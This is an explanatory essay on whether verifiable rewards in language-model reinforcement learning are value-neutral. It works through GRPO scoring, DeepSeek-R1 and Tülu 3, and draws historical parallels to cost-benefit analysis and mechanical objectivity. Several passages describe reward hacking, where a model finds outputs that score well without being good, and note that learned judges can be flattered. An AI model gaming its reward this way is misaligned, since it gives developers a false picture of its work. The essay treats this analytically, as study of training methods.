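# Are Verifiable Rewards Value-Neutral? What Automatic Checking Counts and Leaves Out in AI Training

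## What is a verifiable reward, and in what senses could it be neutral?

A large language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across a very large body of text, then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Much of this later training uses reinforcement learning. The model produces an output, and some procedure gives that output a score, called the reward. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine what it generates) to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

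A verifiable reward is a score from a program or fixed procedure that checks a model's output, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The program might compare a final number with an answer key, or run code against tests. Researchers call training on these scores reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and they call the program or procedure that assigns the score a "checker", "verifier" or "grader".

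Developers often call verifiable rewards objective. People outside the field can easily take this to mean that the finished system is neutral, in the sense that nobody's values went into it. Whether an objective reward makes the system neutral depends on what happens between asking the model a question and updating its weights.

### From a prompt to a score

Nathan Lambert gives a simple example in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The prompt asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 20, and the model writes out its working and puts 77 in a box at the end. A short pattern-matching routine extracts the boxed number and compares it with the stored answer. The two match, so the attempt earns a 1, and nothing before the box affects the score. For code, Lambert's example is a function that returns Fibonacci numbers, tested on whether it returns 0 for input 0, 1 for input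 1 and 55 for input 10. An attempt that passes all three tests earns the reward, though some laboratories give partial credit for passing some of them.

Lambert contrasts these with a prompt that asks for an explanation of opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative a person gives up by making a choice. Many different explanations would be good, and checking them against a stored answer can't determine which is best. Developers have mostly used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for prompts like this one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the standard sequence in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The model first learns to imitate answers written by people. Annotators then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a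 numerical score, and they train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

Reward models are usually fitted on the assumption that the chance of a person preferring one answer depends only on the gap between the two answers' hidden scores. A gap of zero means even odds, and a gap of one point means about a 73% chance that the person prefers the higher-scoring answer. One of the survey's examples comes from PRISM, a dataset that covers 1,500 participants in 75 countries. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the annotator preferred that answer. The label records the preference but not the reason for it. Accuracy, caution and length may all have contributed, and the reward model is fitted to their combined effect.

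RLVR keeps the final stage of this process but gets the reward from a different source. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula in which a checking function replaces the reward model. The rest is the same, including a penalty for drifting too far from the model's earlier behaviour. According to Liu and colleagues, the practical difficulty in RLHF is estimating a hidden quantity from noisy opinions, while RLVR usually has a cleaner score but may have very few passing attempts to learn from.

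### Eight attempts at one multiplication

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a widely used rule for turning scores into updates. The model attempts the same prompt several times, and GRPO compares the attempts with one another.

Suppose the prompt is 37 × 29, the answer key holds 1,073, and five of the model's eight attempts end in 1,073. Those five get a reward of 1 and the other three get 0, so the mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation, a measure of the rewards' spread, is about 0.484. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. A correct attempt gets (1 − 0.625) ÷ 0.484, or about +0.77, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.625) ÷ 0.484, or about −1.29. The software then makes every token in a correct attempt somewhat more likely and every token in a wrong attempt somewhat less likely, in proportion to those numbers, so a lucky guess in a correct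 attempt is reinforced as much as a sound step.

The same arithmetic gives different numbers when the model finds the problem harder or easier:

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Standard deviation | Each correct attempt | Each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 5 | 0.484 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| 7 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
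| 8 | 0 | 0 | none to penalise |

An identical correct answer therefore receives +2.65 in a group where it is the only success and +0.38 in a group with a single failure. If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean. The rule would then divide zero by zero, and in practice it treats the result as zero. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call such groups silent. They prove that, for pass-or-fail rewards, the standard deviation also sets how strongly a prompt pushes the model from its wrong attempts towards its right ones. The push is greatest when the attempts split evenly. They estimate that 44% of groups of eight are silent on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates.

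When all the responses in a group receive the same reward, the reward produces no change in the model, even if every response is bad. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points this out for safety training, where a group of eight unsafe responses with identical rewards is affected only by the penalty for drifting from the earlier model.

A task outside the task mix (the set of tasks developers train on and the share of each kind) produces no attempts and no scores. The model's behaviour on that task may still change, because all tasks share the same parameters, and Lambert reports that gains on training questions carry over to new questions and to some new domains. But no reward guides that change, so if the model gets worse at the task, the training signal won't show it.

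Dividing by the standard deviation also affects what training optimizes. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits this step, so the attempts in the example get +0.375 and −0.625. Bay and Yearick show that training without the division optimizes the plain average success rate. The division gives more weight to problems that the model almost always or almost never solves, and on Big-Math it raises their share of the total push from 13.9% to 24.7%. Two laboratories with the same tasks and the same checker can therefore be training for somewhat different things if only one of them divides by the standard deviation.

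### Where the method came from

GRPO and verifiable rewards began separately. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced GRPO to reduce the computation needed for training. The usual algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs an extra network, typically about as large as the model being trained, to estimate an attempt's expected score. GRPO instead uses the mean score of a group of attempts, which takes much less computation. In that paper, the scores still came from a learned reward model.

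The name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) dates from November 2024, when the Allen Institute for AI released Tülu 3, a family of open models. Lambert, who led the project, recalls that the team first planned to call the method reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards. The final name fit better because a program can test code, or check whether a response follows a precise instruction, even when many different outputs would be right. The idea is older than the name, and Lambert traces it through several systems from 2022 and 2023 that were trained on whether their answers were correct.

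The Tülu 3 experiment was small by later standards, with 29,946 prompts. About half came from two mathematics collections, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems), and the rest were instructions with constraints that a program can test. Lambert and colleagues chose areas where verification was relatively straightforward and left more complex checkers to future work. Their smaller model improved from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, while the 70-billion-parameter version stayed at 93.5%.

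The large gains came when laboratories ran the method for much longer. Lambert names OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek's R1 as the first models to use it successfully. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a preliminary model, R1-Zero, trained using GRPO with 16 attempts per question, without first learning to imitate worked solutions. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Other laboratories soon adopted the method, but Sebastian Raschka's *The State Of LLMs 2025* still describes RLVR as applied mainly to mathematics and code.

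DeepSeek preferred rules because, as *DeepSeek-R1* reports, learned reward models are prone to reward hacking in large-scale training. In reward hacking, the language model finds outputs that score well without being good. Liu and colleagues explain that a reward model can be accurate on average over the answers in its training data and still overrate some unusual ones. Optimization searches for high scores, so it tends to lead the language model towards those overrated answers, many of them unlike anything the annotators saw. Retraining the reward model to keep up takes more computation and complicates the process.

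For the final R1, the laboratory did use learned reward models to score helpfulness and harmlessness, because it had no rule for either. It used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second round of reinforcement learning, because it had found that longer use might lead to reward hacking. It scored reasoning tasks by rules throughout. StepFun's *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) similarly separates tasks "where objective correctness can be reliably assessed" from tasks that need guidance from preferences.

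### The case for calling these rewards objective

DeepSeek says that code tests generate "objective feedback on correctness". Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote in his *2025 LLM Year in Review* (December 2025) that laboratories could train against verifiable rewards for so long because they are "objective (non-gameable) reward functions". Jason Wei, an AI researcher, argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable. The first is "objective truth", which he explains as everyone agreeing on what good solutions are. The others concern speed, scale, low noise and the ability to rank solutions.

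This position has a lot of merit. The product of 37 and 29 is the same whatever the marker's politics, mood or nationality. Anyone with the answer key can rerun the check and get the same result, while a panel of annotators may give a different result the second time. Learned judges also need safeguards against influences that don't affect an answer key. When DeepSeek built its helpfulness model, it had an earlier language model compare each pair of answers four times in randomized order, because position alone could sway the verdict. It also balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers across the dataset. Lambert and colleagues found that adding a reward model's scores to the verifiable rewards made results noisier than using the verifiable rewards alone.

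The argument also applies to how the model reasons, because a reward that depends only on the final answer doesn't dictate the steps that lead to it. *DeepSeek-R1* presents this as an advantage over training on human solutions, which it argues introduce human cognitive biases and limit the model to the level of its examples. On this view, a checker imposes fewer of its developers' preferences than any workable alternative, because they specify a goal that nearly everyone accepts and let the model work out how to reach it. The gain on the mathematics examination is good evidence that this can succeed when the goal is clear.

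"Non-gameable" is too strong, since Lambert and colleagues already saw over-optimization on prompts with checkable constraints, and checkers can make mistakes. The three sources also use "objective" differently. DeepSeek uses it for a match with a test, Karpathy for resistance to exploitation, and Wei for agreement among people. Wei treats that agreement as a condition the task must meet beforehand, so a checker for such a task reflects an existing consensus and cannot create one where people disagree.

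### Four claims that "neutral" can make

None of those three uses quite amounts to neutrality. The word can refer to at least four separate claims, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

One claim is that the verdict does not depend on who submits the answer. If the answer key lists 1,073, that answer passes whether it comes from a student, a professor or a language model. This is close to what historians call mechanical objectivity, the ideal of following rules that leave no room for personal judgment. This claim is the easiest of the four to test, by submitting the same output under another name and seeing whether the score changes.

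A verifiable reward could also be neutral in its standard, meaning that the rule for passing presupposes no contested value. This is hard to dispute for multiplication, but less clear for one of the rewards used to train R1. R1-Zero had mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so DeepSeek added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the target language. A program can compute that proportion in the same way for any text. DeepSeek's tests showed that the reward slightly lowered performance, but the company kept it because people find such text more readable. That was a reasonable trade-off, though a user who wanted only correct answers might have decided otherwise. A program could just as easily check answers against a key that used one government's name for a disputed island.

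Precise criteria make it easier to agree on whether an output meets them, but people can still disagree about what the criteria should be. *CAPE* (Ball, 2025) argues that most requirements become objective once someone fixes the context, and reports a small study in support. Five annotators agreed only moderately on whether an output was good medical advice, but far more on whether it recommended only drugs from a hospital's approved list and flagged the cases where a drug could do harm. With a fully explicit policy, agreement was almost complete. The study comes from a company that promotes this approach, but the result is plausible. It measures agreement about whether an output followed the policy, and two doctors can agree perfectly on that while disagreeing about which drugs belong on the list. Someone has to answer Ball's own question, "Good according to whom, for what purpose, in what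 context?", before the checking starts. Rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for open-ended answers, raise the same issue on a larger scale.

"Neutral" can also describe the selection of tasks, meaning that the selection favours no one's priorities. DeepSeek lists about 26,000 mathematics prompts, 17,000 in code, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems among the reasoning data for R1. Chemistry makes up 46.5% of the science questions and physics 15.5%. Every question is in Chinese or English. The mathematics set leaves out proofs because their correctness is hard to determine, although proving theorems is the main work of professional mathematicians. Law and history have no category of their own in the reasoning data. Even if every check is correct, that doesn't show whether this was the right mix. Some of the imbalance probably reflects what was easy to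 collect and score rather than anyone's considered priorities, but the selection still favours some uses over others.

The last claim, about effects, is that the trained system serves different people and purposes equally well. Only measurements of the finished model can establish this. A balanced mix of training tasks does not guarantee it, and it is possible even with a lopsided mix because skills can transfer from one domain to another. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that the model may reason and reply in English when a user writes in a language other than English or Chinese, and suggests that this may be partly because the base model learned mainly from text in those two languages.

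GRPO can widen a gap of that kind. Suppose a lab gives a model equal numbers of problems in two languages, with the same answer key for both. The model solves each problem in half of its attempts in one language, but in only one attempt in twenty in the other. If it makes eight attempts per problem, a group of eight provides no training signal when every attempt gets the same reward. This will happen to fewer than 1% of groups in the stronger language and about 66% in the weaker one, nearly always because every attempt failed. The model would therefore get far less usable practice in the weaker language, even with the same number of problems and the same impartial checker.

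## Why did earlier institutions replace expert judgment with numbers and rules?

Governments and professions were replacing expert judgment with fixed procedures long before language models existed, and they too called the results objective. The best-known history of this change is *Trust in Numbers* (1995), by the historian of science Theodore Porter. Porter argues that officials and experts usually adopt impersonal rules because outsiders distrust them and have the power to challenge their decisions, rather than because their subject has become exact enough to support numerical rules or because they want to imitate physics.

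*Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (Porter, 1996) uses "objective" to mean the opposite of "subjective", rather than "true". In this sense, a decision is objective if it doesn't depend on who made it, even if it follows a bad rule. Members of a small, close group can settle questions through skill and unwritten shared understandings. Strangers can't check those understandings, so they want a calculation that anyone could repeat. Porter therefore calls quantification "a technology of distance".

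Tax is his plainest example. Nobody has found a formula for the fair amount of tax. Governments write detailed codes because citizens asked simply for a fair share would dwell on their hardships, and an official free to set each person's bill would soon look arbitrary. But accountants search the codes for loopholes, the authorities write new regulations to close them, and the accountants then look for loopholes in those.

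The order in which academic fields adopted formal statistical tests also fits Porter's argument. Psychology and medicine adopted them before physics, which would be surprising if exactness were the cause. In psychology, he reports, the tests came in through parapsychology and educational testing. Parapsychology's claims were so suspect that it needed any evidence of objectivity it could get, and administrators in educational testing were sorting hundreds of thousands of pupils. In medicine, regulators wanted something firmer than a doctor's opinion of a drug. Porter accepts that these fields also had good scientific reasons to use statistics, but he attributes their insistence on a single, almost mechanical method to distrust. Their textbooks presented that method as settled while statisticians still disagreed about it.

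*Testing bibliometric indicators by their prediction of scientists promotions* (2008) quotes Porter's remark that "quantification is a way of making decisions without seeming to decide." He thought quantification appealed most to unelected officials with little authority of their own. In his account, experts who work under rule by numbers have usually given up some of their own judgment, although critics often describe such rule as rule by experts. Economists can work close to political power only as long as others believe that they are applying a method and adding no judgment of their own.

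### The Army Corps of Engineers

Porter's main American case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which plans and builds federal dams, levees and waterways. According to his chapter *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, the Corps had little need for standard methods early in the twentieth century because people usually accepted its numbers on its authority alone. In 1927 Congress told it to study every major river basin in the country, and the National Academies' *Analytical Methods and Approaches for Water Resources Project Planning* (2004) notes that the resulting reports used some estimates of benefits and costs to discipline a growing programme. But the methods could be very loose. The members of Congress who oversaw the Corps were eager to win projects for their own districts and rarely checked its arithmetic closely.

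The Flood Control Act of 1936 turned an old expectation into a legal requirement. Before Congress could authorize a flood-control project, the Corps had to find that the project's benefits exceeded its costs, giving a benefit-cost ratio above one. The National Academies report quotes Porter's description of the act as a heroic effort by Congress "to control its own bad habits". The requirement did not abruptly change how the Corps worked. But Depression-era water laws also hugely increased spending, which gave more people a reason to object, and the ratio gave them a specific figure to dispute.

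By about 1940 the Corps's figures were bitterly disputed. Railroads thought the government should not build waterways that competed with them, and electricity companies saw public dams as creeping socialism. Both sent representatives to the congressional hearings on public works, which had traditionally been cosy. They made the Corps explain how it sampled, how it predicted the freight on a new waterway, how it calculated the savings over other kinds of transport and what interest rate it assumed. The electricity companies complained that its estimates ignored how demand for power varies over a day. These opponents seldom won, but Porter says their questions made it very difficult for the Corps to defend its discretion.

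Fights with other agencies did more damage. The Bureau of Reclamation built irrigation dams in the western states, and both it and the Corps wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California. Under a presidential directive, the balance between irrigation and flood-control benefits was to decide which agency got the job. The two agencies measured benefits differently and got contradictory answers. Congress backed the Corps, and President Franklin Roosevelt backed the Bureau. Jerome Ravetz's review *In Numbers We Trust* (1997) adds that small and large farmers manipulated the rival calculations for their own ends. The open fighting lasted more than a decade.

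A numerical test had failed to settle the matter because each side could choose how to compute the number. The agencies tried to negotiate a common method, and when that failed they had to look for a justification in economic theory. They recruited academic economists to help, under pressure from the Bureau of the Budget and later the courts. So the engineers built cost-benefit analysis before economists gave it a theory, and they built it to survive attacks. Porter attributes its rise to "bureaucratic conflict in a context of overwhelming public distrust" (quoted in David Livingstone's *Why We Trust Numbers More Than People*).

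### Experts who kept their discretion

French state engineers successfully resisted similar pressure to turn their judgment into rules that anyone could apply. In a review essay on *Trust in Numbers*, Rob Hagendijk summarizes Porter's explanation that the engineers were a professional elite, firmly integrated into a centralized state. They were as capable of calculation as the Americans but had less need to prove that calculation was all they did.

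Ravetz describes how accountants and actuaries (the specialists who calculate insurance risks) also resisted in Victorian England. They deflected government attempts to impose standard accounting methods on insurance firms, even though the industry had already had serious scandals. They asked the public to rely on their skill, argued that too much openness would cause unnecessary alarm, and proposed that regulation work through informal, private understandings.

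American accountants made much the same case in the 1920s and 1930s and largely lost. Their leaders said that accountancy was an art of interpretation and that figures alone often mislead. Government regulators feared that, without standard categories, investors would lose confidence in company accounts. The profession had to create its own standards board to stop the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets, from dictating everything. Porter sees this as the mark of a weak profession because he defines an elite as the people entitled to use discretion in matters of public interest.

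The accountants are the best evidence for his thesis. Company accounts were no more exact a subject on one side of the Atlantic than on the other, and practitioners on both sides offered similar arguments, so differences in their standing are a plausible reason for the different outcomes. But the comparison covers only a few cases, from countries and periods that differed in many other ways. In the Corps's case, spending and opposition grew together, so it is hard to say how much of the change came from distrust and how much from the size of the programme. The history shows that distrust can produce strict rules without any gain in exactness, but not that strict rules always start that way.

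The French and British experts did not necessarily serve the public better. Ravetz calls the British style closed and paternalistic, and he blames much of the "mad cow" epidemic on government complacency, including the failure to keep a database of affected cattle and herds. In an interview with Adam Florin for the magazine Triple Canopy, Porter warns against idealizing a welfare system in which a few officials hand out benefits according to their own sense of need. Such officials may respond to the suffering of people near them, and the system is especially bad for people whom others see as different. A rule that nobody can bend "enforces a kind of equality", he says, though he would still let professional discretion temper it. This fairness is an advantage whether or not rules make decisions more accurate.

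### Where values entered the arithmetic

The 1936 act required the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers to compare benefits with costs, counting benefits "to whomsoever they may accrue", but it didn't define a benefit. An interviewee in the Corps' oral history *Water Resources People and Issues* points out that Congress never specified how to calculate benefits, which left the Corps free to include recreation. To compare recreation with costs, someone had to put a price on activities such as a day at a lake.

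*Objectivity Laundering*, an extract from philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's book *The Score* (2026), retells an example he credits to Porter. The National Park Service used cost-benefit analysis to justify its investments. It could estimate the extra profits of local businesses fairly objectively, but it also needed a figure for what a visit was worth to the visitor. A 1948 analysis set this figure at 12.5 cents per visitor per day.

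Even if every other number is accurate, whether a project passes can depend on what someone thinks an afternoon outdoors is worth. Suppose a reservoir costs $1,000,000 a year, provides $900,000 a year in flood protection and power, and attracts a million visitor-days a year. At 12.5 cents each, the visits add $125,000, so the ratio of benefits to costs is 1.025 and the project passes. At 5 cents each, they add $50,000, so the ratio is 0.95 and the project fails. The break-even value is 10 cents.

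The Corps still assigns values of this kind. Its memorandum *Unit Day Values for Recreation, Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) lists them as one of three permitted methods. The others are the travel cost method, which infers a site's value from what visitors spend to reach it, and contingent valuation, which asks people what they would pay. Both use evidence about visitors, so they leave less to the analyst's judgment. They also involve a choice, because a measure based on spending gives more weight to people with more to spend.

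The discount rate affects almost every such calculation. Analysts use it to convert future money into its value today, by dividing a sum due in *t* years by (1 + *r*)^*t*, where *r* is the annual rate. Nguyen imagines investing $1,000 in a chocolate factory that will return $1,100 next year. At a rate of 5%, the return is worth $1,100 ÷ 1.05, or about $1,048 today, which is more than $1,000, so the investment is worth making. At 20%, the return is worth $1,100 ÷ 1.20, or about $917, so the investment is not worth making. (Nguyen gives $880 for the second case, which comes from taking 20% off $1,100, but the conclusion is the same.) At exactly 10%, the return is worth the $1,000 invested.

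The effect is much larger over the life of a dam. Suppose a dam costs $20 million today and yields $1 million a year for fifty years. At 3%, those benefits are worth about $25.7 million, for a ratio of 1.29. At 7%, they are worth about $13.8 million, for a ratio of 0.69. The choice of rate can decide real cases. The Congressional Research Service's *Discount Rates in the Economic Evaluation of U.S. Army Corps of Engineers Projects* (2016) reported that some projects already authorized by Congress had uncertain funding prospects because they fell short of the executive branch's threshold at a 7% rate. Nguyen argues that no rate is objectively correct, because the rate expresses how much the future matters compared with the present. Evidence about the returns on other investments can narrow the range of rates, but it can't fully settle how much a flood in fifty years should count against a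 tax bill this year.

Nguyen calls the general process "objectivity laundering", after the way criminals pass dirty money through enough clean transactions to hide where it came from. One of the two ways he describes is to bury a value choice under a long calculation, as with the 12.5 cents and the discount rate. He finds an early case in the historian Mary Poovey's work on double-entry bookkeeping, a method of recording and cross-checking accounts that merchants used before the rise of modern science. Its rules were so clear that anyone could check the sums, which made the books credible. But no rule governed the value a merchant first gave each item in his stock, so that value could be a guess or a lie.

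The other way is to replace a complicated quality with a simpler one that really is objective. A student once suggested to Nguyen that weight loss was an objective measure of getting fit and healthy. A scale does measure weight objectively, but using weight to stand for health is a value choice, and no improvement to the scale would reveal it. Wine scores are a subtler example. Professional tasters judge wine without food to keep scores stable, since a wine that is superb with roast chicken may be dull with a peppery steak. But for many drinkers, much of the pleasure is in how the wine goes with food. High scores sell wine, so many producers have moved towards big, fruity wines that do well when tasted alone.

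"Laundering" describes the process well when the public sees only the final ratio, but less well when opponents can see the calculations. Anyone who reads the 1948 analysis can find the 12.5 cents, object to it and recompute the result with another figure, which nobody can do with an engineer's unexplained opinion. The railroads could question the Corps's interest rate because the Corps had to use one. Substitution is harder to catch this way, because an auditor could check every entry in a table of weights, find no mistakes, and never ask whether the table measured health.

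### Mechanical objectivity and thin rules

Scientists have also tried to keep their own judgment out of their results, though less in response to hostile outsiders. *Objectivity* (2007), by the historians of science Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison, examines scientific atlases, the collections of images that researchers use as reference standards. A review in American Scientist (2008) summarizes their argument. Eighteenth-century naturalists aimed at what the book calls truth-to-nature. They drew snowflakes as perfectly symmetrical to show the underlying form, which they thought took taste and learning to see. By the mid-nineteenth century, many scientists had come to see such improvement as a fault. They wanted images that seemed to come directly from specimens, made by photography or by a stylus marking a rotating drum, and the photographs showed that real snowflakes are never perfectly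 proportioned.

Daston and Galison call the new ideal mechanical objectivity. They insist that it was a moral ideal and the camera didn't create it. Francis Galton, the founder of eugenics, used photography for the older purpose when he combined portraits of many people into a single "type". Scientists came to expect one another to be self-disciplined and self-effacing, and to work almost like machines.

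The ideal proved too strict, because by the end of the century it seemed that nobody could remove the observer's traits entirely. In the twentieth century, many fields accepted what Daston and Galison call trained judgment. Laboratories taught staff to interpret particle tracks in photographs and lines in the spectra of stars. For mapping the Moon's surface or diagramming damage to a brain, a skilled drawing could be more useful than a photograph. Ravetz makes a related point about *Trust in Numbers*, whose last chapter describes how leading high-energy physicists rely more on a nuanced assessment of one another's reliability than on formal procedure. Some of the most exact sciences therefore leave a good deal to judgment, which suggests that exactness does not make judgment unnecessary.

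Daston's later book *Rules* (2022) distinguishes "thick" rules from "thin" ones. According to *What Are Rules For?*, an interview with her in The Nation, thick rules are flexible and leave room for discretion in unusual cases, while thin rules are rigid, like an algorithm, and presuppose a stable world. Thick rules often come with examples, caveats and exceptions, and applying them takes experience. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's page on the book says that people built experience and discretion into their rules for more than two thousand years, from antiquity to the Enlightenment. The habit of treating rules and judgment as opposites is modern. In Jack Gross's *An interview with Lorraine Daston*, she says she came to the subject through the Cold War, when some American researchers held that the core forms of reasoning could be reduced to rules a machine could execute.

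Daston accepts thin rules for simple arithmetic, where every case is foreseeable, but they cause trouble when cases vary in ways the rule-maker did not expect. People who apply a thin rule can often soften it, and Porter notes that even accountants hide many acts of judgment behind an appearance of routine. A program that compares a model's answer with a stored one cannot soften its rule, so people must build in any judgment before it checks the first answer.

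### How far the comparison with AI laboratories goes

These historians wrote about engineers, accountants and naturalists, so applying their work to verifiable rewards is an inference. The closest parallel is distrust of a judge that others can influence. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), a paper on training models where exact checking is impossible, says verifiable rewards succeed because they are "reliable and not directly manipulable by the policy", meaning the model being trained. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, says that a program checking whether tests pass "can't be flattered the way a learned scorer can". DeepSeek had the same worry when it used fixed rules to score R1's reasoning. A congressional committee that wanted dams and a reward model that overrates long answers are both poor judges, and a fixed test seems to solve the problem in each case.

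The guide says that verifiable rewards are hard to game "when the proxy equals the goal", a proxy being a measurable quantity used in place of the thing one cares about. This condition is Nguyen's second pattern described from an engineer's perspective. If the goal is the product of 37 and 29, the answer key measures the goal itself and there is nothing to launder. Nguyen says that large-scale measurement works best for such qualities, which are stable across contexts, which people can count mechanically and which involve no value decision. Problems arise when a laboratory treats a passed test as a measure of something larger, such as good software or sound reasoning.

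Statistical methods and automatic checking can also both reshape the problems people work on. Porter says that some disciplines redefined their problems, and sometimes narrowed them, to suit statistical methods. *What Broke & Why* advises readers to make a task verifiable if they possibly can, and acknowledges that its own tasks were chosen partly because a program could check them. Neither case need involve deception, since people with a powerful tool tend to look for problems that fit it.

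The motives differ, though. In Porter's account, the Corps standardized its methods so that it could defend its decisions. Laboratories adopted automatic checking mainly because it worked and was cheap enough to run at enormous scale. *What Broke & Why* stresses that a program returns the same score every time, almost instantly and at almost no cost, without running a second model. The gains in mathematics gave them a reason to continue that had nothing to do with public trust. Laboratories also kept learned judges where they had no rule, as DeepSeek did for helpfulness. An institution anxious to appear impartial might have avoided doing so.

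No outside critic forced laboratories to adopt verifiable rewards either. The closest thing to such pressure came earlier in the history of automatic scoring in AI. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), an interview study of language-processing researchers, found that senior academics remembered a small "higher trust" field in which people judged research through personal connections. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research funder, gave them "patient money" with no required deliverables. As the field grew, personal connections could no longer organize it, and shared tests with numerical scores replaced them. One participant summed up DARPA's attitude after a new director arrived in 2001 as "show me the metrics".

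DARPA had been moving toward mechanical scoring since the 1980s. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) traces the change to an influential complaint that researchers were "deceived by the glamour" of theory when they should have looked at performance. The response was the Common Task Framework, in which competitors receive the same training data, work on the same task and submit their systems to a scoring referee. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) says that DARPA had the authority and the money to make this the norm. Much as in Porter's account, an expert community grew, a powerful outsider stopped trusting its judgment, and a mechanical score replaced that judgment.

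Distrust of expert judgment helps to explain why so many questions with stored answers were available for verifiable rewards. Tülu 3's mathematics prompts, for example, came from GSM8K and MATH, which other researchers had created as benchmarks. But distrust doesn't explain the decision to train on these questions, since laboratories could have kept using benchmarks to measure finished systems without turning automatic checks into rewards.

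The most important difference for neutrality is who has to obey the rule. The Corps's engineers gave up some of their own discretion, and the tax code limits the tax inspector as well as the taxpayer. An AI laboratory applies its checker to a model but remains free to change the tasks, rewrite the checker or give one subject ten times the weight of another. In this respect, the laboratory is more like the merchant who set the opening values in his own books than the Corps at a hostile hearing.

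Those hearings did much to make the Corps's numbers trustworthy. The railroads and electricity companies had money at stake and their own experts, and they made the agency state its assumptions aloud. A reward can be just as mechanical without anyone having questioned it like this. DeepSeek chose to publish the mix of R1's reasoning tasks, but no rival with a railroad's standing was there to ask why law and history had no category.

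## When did fixed rules beat judgment, and when did they distort what they measured?

The Corps of Engineers' opponents made it defend its figures, but a defensible figure can still lead to a worse decision than an experienced engineer would have made. Researchers have directly tested rules against experts on one large class of decisions, those that depend on predicting what will happen to a person, and the rules have usually done at least as well.

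### Formulas against clinicians

In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of men released on parole from Illinois prisons. He chose 21 factors, such as age, type of offence and whether a man had held a job, and counted how many were in each man's favour. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that only one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

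Prison psychiatrists had judged the men too. Of the men one psychiatrist expected to violate parole, 30% did so, and for another psychiatrist the figure was 51%. Burgess's count, with a cutoff of ten favourable factors, also got 51%. The count was therefore no better here than the better psychiatrist, but a parole board can't easily tell in advance which psychiatrist is better. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) instead report three psychiatrists, who did slightly better than the count at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure. The psychiatrists also left many cases undecided, while the count gave a prediction for every man.

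The gap between 30% and 51% suggests that a prisoner's prospects could depend on who examined him, although the figures don't show how often two psychiatrists disagreed about the same man. Ball's annotators also agreed only moderately on what counted as good medical advice. Choosing more senior experts may not help much, since Grove and Meehl found that experience and years of training made little difference to how clinicians compared with formulas.

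In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared a specialist's informal judgment with a formula or table. The formula or table did as well or better in every study. In a 1943 study, college counsellors predicted new students' grades after interviewing them and reading their test results, personality scores and an eight-page personal record. An equation that used only an aptitude score and high-school grades did about as well for women and better for men.

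Another of these studies, from 1941, compared predictions of how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. A 30-item scale predicted the outcome correctly for about 81% of 343 patients, and the psychiatric staff did so for about 45%. These figures combine the results that Grove and Meehl give for each level of recovery. The staff probably had an advantage, because their colleagues rated the outcomes, and those ratings were unlikely to be fully independent of the predictions. But many of the 30 items were psychiatrists' impressions of a patient's character, so the scale still needed expert observers and replaced only their way of combining the observations into a prediction.

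Grove later led a larger review, covering 136 studies and 617 comparisons. The predictions ranged from medical diagnoses and success in training to parole violations and business bankruptcies. The review included only studies that compared the two methods on the same cases and gave the clinicians at least as much information as the formula. In most studies, the clinicians had more. Grove and Meehl treated a difference as meaningful if it was about as large as that between being right 50% and 60% of the time. By that standard, the formula won in 64 studies, the clinicians won in 8, and the remaining 64 were roughly ties. In the full report, published in 2000, Grove and four colleagues found that mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, clinicians did substantially better in 6% to 16% of the studies.

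The reviewers had hoped to find areas where clinicians did better, but the eight studies that favoured them had nothing obvious in common. Recht summarizes a separate 2006 review with similar results. Of 48 predictions, 52% favoured the statistical method, 38% were comparable and 10% favoured clinicians. Since ties were so common, it is more accurate to say that formulas rarely lose than that they usually win. Grove and Meehl argue that a tie should count for the formula because it generally costs less to use, which is reasonable when accuracy and cost are all that matter.

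### Why scoring by averages favours a rule

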